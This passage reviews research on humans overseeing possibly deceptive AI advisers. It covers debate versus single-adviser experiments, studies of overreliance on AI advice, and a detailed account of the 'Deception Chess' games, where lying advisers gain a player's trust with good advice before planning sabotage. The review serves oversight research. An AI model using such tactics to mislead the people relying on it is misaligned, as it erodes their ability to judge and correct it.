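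Asking more questions did not make it safe to rely on a single adviser. Judges used an average of 4.0 rounds in consultancies and 2.7 in debates, yet dishonest advisers fooled them 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they couldn't get the key evidence out of the adviser. Their average score was −1.24, worse than the −1 they would have earned by answering 50% and ending the session at once. Penalties for extra rounds lowered the score by at most about 0.2. It fell more because judges had become too confident in wrong answers.

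Later results are mixed. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% with a single adviser. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found equal accuracy after one turn and after two, but its judges were language models.

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments about little-known scientific and technological developments. The AI debaters each had three turns of up to 100 words. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while the accuracy of judges with a single AI adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the two groups began ten points apart, and their final scores differ by 9 points with a standard error of about 8, so the study is better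 evidence that debate corrected some people's beliefs than that it beat a single adviser. Every debate had the same length, so the study can't show whether three turns were better than one or two.

Letting people question a good AI without limits may also be hard to improve on. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which structured help for human judges gave no overall advantage over letting them consult a strong model freely. It notes that debate had beaten single advisers in experiments where the adviser argued for the right answer only half the time. People who question an adviser that is usually right start from a much better position, though its rare errors may be harder to notice.

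### How people spend a conversation

Under a cap on turns, a request for the answer counts the same as a careful question. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, using puzzles from the board games Othello and Connect Four. In the Othello study, 111 people made the first move of an endgame alone and could then talk to an assistant based on GPT-5.5. Afterwards they played two similar endgames without help. The researchers gave the assistant the best next move each time, so its advice varied much more in form than in quality.

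People who explained their own thinking to the assistant did better when they later played alone (a correlation of 0.36), while those who asked directly for solutions did worse (−0.22). Later play was also better when the assistant had explained the position and worse when it had only supplied the next move.

These correlations are modest and don't show that thinking aloud caused the improvement, since people who understand Othello better may find it easier to describe their thinking. The study also can't measure how well people correct bad advice, because they received none. But someone who only asks for moves has no way to notice a bad one, even if the rules allow many turns.

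The Othello study required each person to send at least five messages, which a person could do by asking for five moves. A cap of five messages would affect people just as unevenly, since someone who explains their reasoning might use all five on one difficult move, while someone who only wants answers could get five moves. If a cap is meant to encourage independent thought, limiting the number of moves the AI may reveal would be more precise than limiting messages.

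### Long series of decisions

Participants in experiments on AI advice often make 20 to 50 decisions in a row. If they become careless towards the end, long sessions may cause some of the overreliance in these studies. Capping the number of decisions would then improve their oversight.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, tested this with 47 people who read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options. An AI's prediction appeared above each biography, and for some participants the system also highlighted the words behind it. The researchers divided the biographies into ten blocks of five, each with exactly one wrong prediction, and randomised their order. Some people completed all ten blocks in one session, while others received one block at a time on their phones, at least an hour apart.

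In the single sessions, overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, from roughly 47% in the first block to 60% in the last. The time people spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. They may have become tired or bored, but they may also have sped up with practice or learned to trust an AI that was right four times out of five. The same explanations could apply to Anthropic's testers, who also caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

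Splitting the work into short sessions did not clearly reduce overreliance, as it should have if tiredness was the main cause. Overreliance was higher on average in the short sessions, and it rose over the series for people who saw explanations but fell slightly for those who did not. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may have been more annoying than restful.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Each of the four groups had only about 12 people, and the analysis treated a group's average in each block as an independent observation, although the same people contributed to every block. When Zhang and colleagues compared overreliance person by person, they found no significant difference between the groups.

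If the same trend held in other experiments, a study with 20 decisions would record about 2 points more overreliance than its first five decisions, and a study with 50 would record about 7 points more. People in the single sessions matched nearly half of the wrong predictions in the first block, when they had hardly had time to get tired. Some of them would have made the same mistakes without the AI, and nobody recorded first answers that could show how many, but a long series can't have caused those early errors.

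## Deception Chess: games played with lying advisers

Deception Chess was an informal experiment that users of the online forum LessWrong ran in 2023. Weak chess players took advice from stronger ones, some of whom wanted them to lose. The weak players had limited time and couldn't take back a move. The organisers completed only two games, which can illustrate how these rules act together but are too few to measure the effect of any single rule.

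The idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. He wanted to know whether people could use AIs to work out how to make AI safe if they couldn't tell which AIs were helping honestly. In October 2023, a LessWrong user called Zane turned this into a game with three roles:

- The player is the weakest.
- The opponent is strong enough to beat the player almost every time.
- The three advisers are stronger still. One tries to help, and the other two secretly try to make the player lose.

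Human advisers stood in for the AIs. Zane didn't let them use chess programs, because the player was supposed to judge the advisers' own reasoning, or their lies about it.

A player without help should lose, and one who always follows the honest adviser should win. The result should therefore depend on whether the player can recognise good advice. One reader noted that Yudkowsky hadn't asked for a stronger opponent, and that losing to a weaker opponent because of bad advice would be more damning.

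### How much time to allow

Zane first suggested about four hours a side. Another option was to give the advisers four minutes to write their advice on each move and the player another four to read it and decide. Zane wasn't sure how long the opponent should then get.

Four hours over 40 moves comes to six minutes per move, while the separate allowances add up to eight. The separate allowances also protect the player's thinking time, because on a single clock a liar can do damage just by talking at length. But four minutes on every move would stop the player from saving time on easy moves for a hard one. The countdown on each of the pathologists' images has the same drawback.

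One reader wanted the player to have plenty of time, because a loss would be less interesting if the player just couldn't understand the advice quickly enough. But with enough time, the player could ask the advisers to play out the rest of the game against each other, then copy the winner's next move. A liar could win that game only by playing well, so the player would get good moves without having to judge the advisers.

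Zane ruled out trial games and thought the clock should be too short to play one, because people who receive a plan from an AI can't first test it somewhere safe to see whether it destroys the world.

A reader replied that arguing about a move is already a bit like playing it out, because each adviser says what would happen next. The reader proposed a cap on consultation, with each adviser making one recommendation and perhaps answering one question. Zane thought either this or a short clock might work. So a longer clock would have reduced the pressure on the player, but it would also have let the advisers expose lies in a way that may not be possible outside chess.

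### Game 1: good moves and misplaced trust

Zane (2023) reports in *Deception Chess* that the first game had a three-hour limit and that the group used about two and a half hours. The opponent, a chess program called Komodo 12, moved within seconds, so the player's side had nearly all of that time, or about four minutes for each of the 37 moves, including discussion.

Zane roughly estimated the chess ratings as 800 to 900 for the player, Alex, 1,200 to 1,300 for Komodo and 1,500 to 1,600 for the advisers. By the standard rating formula, Alex alone would have scored between 5 and 15 points in 100 games against Komodo, counting a draw as half a point. He won with the advisers' help. The win is mildly encouraging, but Komodo gave away several pawns, and Zane reports no games in which Alex played Komodo without advisers.

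Alex concentrated on judging the moves instead of testing the advisers. He avoided positions that looked risky and gave a lot of weight to moves that all three advisers supported. He found it much easier to choose between suggestions than to find a good move himself, and he could tell he was playing better than usual.

Looking for unanimous support makes sense because it must include the honest adviser, while a majority could consist of the two liars. But an honest adviser can be wrong. Alex's first big mistake was a pawn move that one of the liars suggested and nobody strongly opposed. Zane, the organiser and honest adviser, had missed Komodo's reply.

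Alex was less successful at judging the advisers. One liar, Adam Yedidia, confessed near the end, leaving Alex to decide whether Zane or a user called Aphyer was honest. Alex gave Aphyer a 70% chance of being honest, but Aphyer was the other liar. One wrong guess at 70% is weak evidence of poor judgment, since a well-calibrated person gets three in ten such guesses wrong.

More worryingly, Aphyer won this trust by giving mostly good advice while planning to betray Alex later, but Komodo's position collapsed first. Aphyer thought another 15 moves would probably have been enough to sabotage Alex, who had already played Aphyer's alternative on at least one move without waiting for the others to comment. Judging the moves may have worked partly because the most trusted liar had not yet tried anything serious.

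Aphyer did try to mislead Alex on move 21, when Alex was choosing between an aggressive square for his queen and a quieter one. Zane recommended the aggressive square. Aphyer privately agreed and so argued against it, warning that Komodo could trap the queen there and that Zane was probably plotting to help Komodo. Alex chose the quieter square. Aphyer had made up the danger, but a chess program later found that Komodo really could have trapped the queen, so the lie saved Alex from a blunder that might have lost the game.

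On that move, Alex was right to follow a liar instead of the honest adviser. An adviser's intentions should predict the quality of the advice better when the adviser is much stronger, because a strong liar is less likely to recommend the best move by accident.

Suspicion also led Alex to reject good advice. On move 30, Zane recommended a sacrifice that would have led to a simple winning position, but Alex thought it looked like a trick and played something else, though he still won. Zane later wondered whether an honest adviser should avoid recommending moves that look suspicious. A reader suggested that the adviser name the best move, admit that it looks suspicious and offer a safer alternative.

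### Game 2: a rook for a queen

The second player, Max, was new to chess. His opponent was Komodo 10, which has an official rating of 1,400 on Chess.com, though Zane considered that inflated. The three advisers had ratings of about 1,900 on the site. The time limit was again three hours, and the group used a little over two.

Max, playing Black, was ahead after 21 moves. Each side had a queen, two rooks and a knight, but he had eight pawns to White's five. His knight could capture a rook in the corner (22...Nxa1). But his queen stood undefended next to White's queen, so White could capture it on the next move.

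Blake, one of the liars, told Max to take the rook. Conor, the honest adviser, insisted that this was a horrible blunder. The group felt short of time, and Max took the rook immediately. White took his queen and checkmated him 11 moves later.

Max could have won the rook safely by capturing White's queen first. If White had then captured Max's queen, his knight could still have taken the rook. Instead, he took the rook first and lost his queen, which players usually count as worth nine pawns to a rook's five.

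Max could have seen the danger just by asking what White could capture next. An experienced player does this in seconds, but a beginner may not think to do it. Max also didn't stop to find out why Conor objected. If the rules had let him take the move back after White's reply, he would probably have noticed the mistake in time to undo it, because White had just captured his queen.

Max didn't have to move at once, since almost one of his three hours remained when the game ended. Zane blamed Max's fear of running out of time later, which often kept him from thinking for long. This fear is understandable because nobody knows how many moves a game will last. Three hours allows more than five minutes per move in a game of 33 moves but only three in a game of 60. Even so, Max could have taken another minute to hear Conor's objection.

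Zane also thought the wider gap in skill helped the liars. The advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with Max, so they argued from general principles, and Conor found it harder to show that his advice was better. This may explain some of Max's earlier choices, but not the decisive one, where Conor only had to point out one capture.

Max also thought there was only one liar, and this misunderstanding of the rules may have mattered. On move 17, Conor wanted him to exchange queens, while the two liars, Blake and Henri, recommended a knight move. If there had been only one liar, at least one of those two would have been honest, so Max had some reason to follow their advice. Exchanging queens then would have made the later disaster impossible, which is one way that errors can build up over a game.

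After the game, Max said he was sure Blake had been lying. When he learned that there was a second liar, he correctly named Henri with 90% confidence. Max identified both liars but lost his game, whereas Alex had won despite trusting the wrong adviser. However, Max gave his verdict after the game, and the lost queen may have convinced him about Blake.

### Whether haste spoiled the test

Zane described the short clock and Max's confusion about notation as confounders, outside influences that make a result hard to interpret. A reader disagreed, arguing that people who ask AIs for help with a problem they don't understand will also be confused, make basic errors and run short of time, so the experiment should include all of this. The reader considered preventing such errors part of the advisers' job. An honest adviser could have asked for a break to explain the notation, and if the presence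 of liars made that impossible, it would be worth knowing.

Another reader accepted this argument about the clock but not about the notation, because a beginner who keeps misreading moves would lose even with three honest advisers. Zane then agreed that the clock was part of the design and that "confounder" was probably the wrong word, but still thought a longer game would be more realistic.

A test of how people would do in realistic conditions should include time pressure, but blaming the liars for a loss requires knowing how the same player would have done under the same clock with honest advisers. For example, no liar caused Max to confuse two pawn moves on move 15. A few games with three honest advisers would have begun to show whether he could win at all. Before the first game, a reader suggested two other controls: the player facing the opponent alone, and the opponent facing an adviser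 who had to write out explanations. Zane reports none of these control games.

One reader proposed replacing a single two-hour game with four to six games of 20 to 30 minutes. Others doubted that this would leave enough time for advice and discussion, since a 30-minute limit allows about 50 seconds per move in a 35-move game. The first reader replied that the player could consult the advisers only at critical moments. This approach would produce more results for the same effort, but, like a cap on consultations, it would also test whether players can recognise those moments.

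Another suggestion was to play ten games against an opponent of equal strength, so that a player without advice would win about five. Ignoring draws, such a player would win eight or more by luck about 5% of the time, so ten games could reveal only a large effect.

### Positions without a clock

Zane also planned to test separate positions with anonymous advisers. According to *Suggestions for chess puzzles*, each position needed one clearly best move that the advisers could find and the player couldn't. Most of these moves would bring a long-term advantage instead of an immediate capture, because captures are easier to check. Separate positions are efficient because in a whole game, liars have to tell the truth most of the time to keep the player's trust. One chess player thought they might lie on only about three moves in a game.

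Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, tried something similar without a clock. He invented two AI advisers, wrote all their arguments himself and asked readers to choose a move. In one position, readers could question both advisers. One reader questioned them at length, became 75% confident that the deceptive one was honest and played the move it recommended. A chess program scored that move at −2, roughly a two-pawn disadvantage, and the best move at +2. The reader had also mentioned two other moves as a bluff, to see how the advisers would respond, and both scored higher than the recommended move, at 0.

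In the other position, at least three readers preferred the deceptive adviser's move, although the two moves were close in quality. One of them, who spent more than 20 minutes on the position, initially favoured the honest adviser's move but rejected it because the supporting analysis was too long to follow. By then, they were too tired to check the other adviser as carefully. As in the debates about reading comprehension, opposing advisers didn't make the good advice easy to find.

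Zane later wrote that the project never got beyond two games, and suggested that language models with access to chess programs could now play every role. Land, an experienced chess player, proposed a variant with separate positions and sometimes no liar, but reported no results. The closest later test is Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester's *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), in which AI agents chose chess moves together. Warning the agents about a possible liar improved their play when there was a liar but worsened it when there wasn't. No published study appears to have repeated the two games with a human player and lying AI advisers.

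### A controlled version

The two games differed in the player, the opponent, the advisers and the gap in skill, so comparing them can't show why Alex won and Max lost. The advisers also knew the experiment's purpose, which may have affected how they lied and how hard they argued.

A controlled version could test paused clocks and takebacks together, giving every player the same positions and written advice. While players read and checked the advice, the clock would run for half of them and pause for the other half. Within each half, some players could take a move back after seeing the opponent's reply. Everyone would know the rules in advance. This design would measure each effect separately and show whether takebacks help more when the clock is running.

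Some positions should come with honest advice only, to measure how often players fail to follow good advice. *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice Evidence from Chess Players* reports that high-quality advice raised the share of correct answers by 9.6 percentage points among both stronger and weaker players. Stronger players could have gained 22 points, and weaker players 30, by following advice whenever it was likely to help. If players did badly with liars present, some of the loss might come from a general reluctance to follow advice.

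Researchers would also need to know what players would have done without advice. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, had already proposed chess with an adviser that might be friendly or deceptive. They suggested an answer-first rule, under which the player chooses a move before seeing the advice and can then only keep it or switch to one the adviser proposed. This initial choice should have its own time allowance so that it doesn't add to the time pressure.

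Takebacks would help most with errors like Max's, where the opponent's next move reveals the damage. They would help little with moves that slowly weaken a position, and liars who knew about the takebacks would probably recommend such moves. Advice written in advance can't adapt this way, so the experiment might overstate how much takebacks protect people. A takeback is also a small trial run of the kind Zane wanted to exclude, so the results would apply only to decisions that people can reverse.

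Two games are far too few to measure any of these effects. Suppose players follow 50% of bad suggestions with a running clock and 40% with a paused one. Researchers would need about 390 bad suggestions under each type of clock, or 780 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They could use the same suggestions to study takebacks. At three lies per game and two hours per game, this would take 260 games, or about 520 hours. If players instead spent five minutes on each of a set of separate positions, the bad suggestions would take 65 hours, plus the time for positions with honest advice. Researchers would actually need more bad suggestions than this, because some players would be easier to fool than others.
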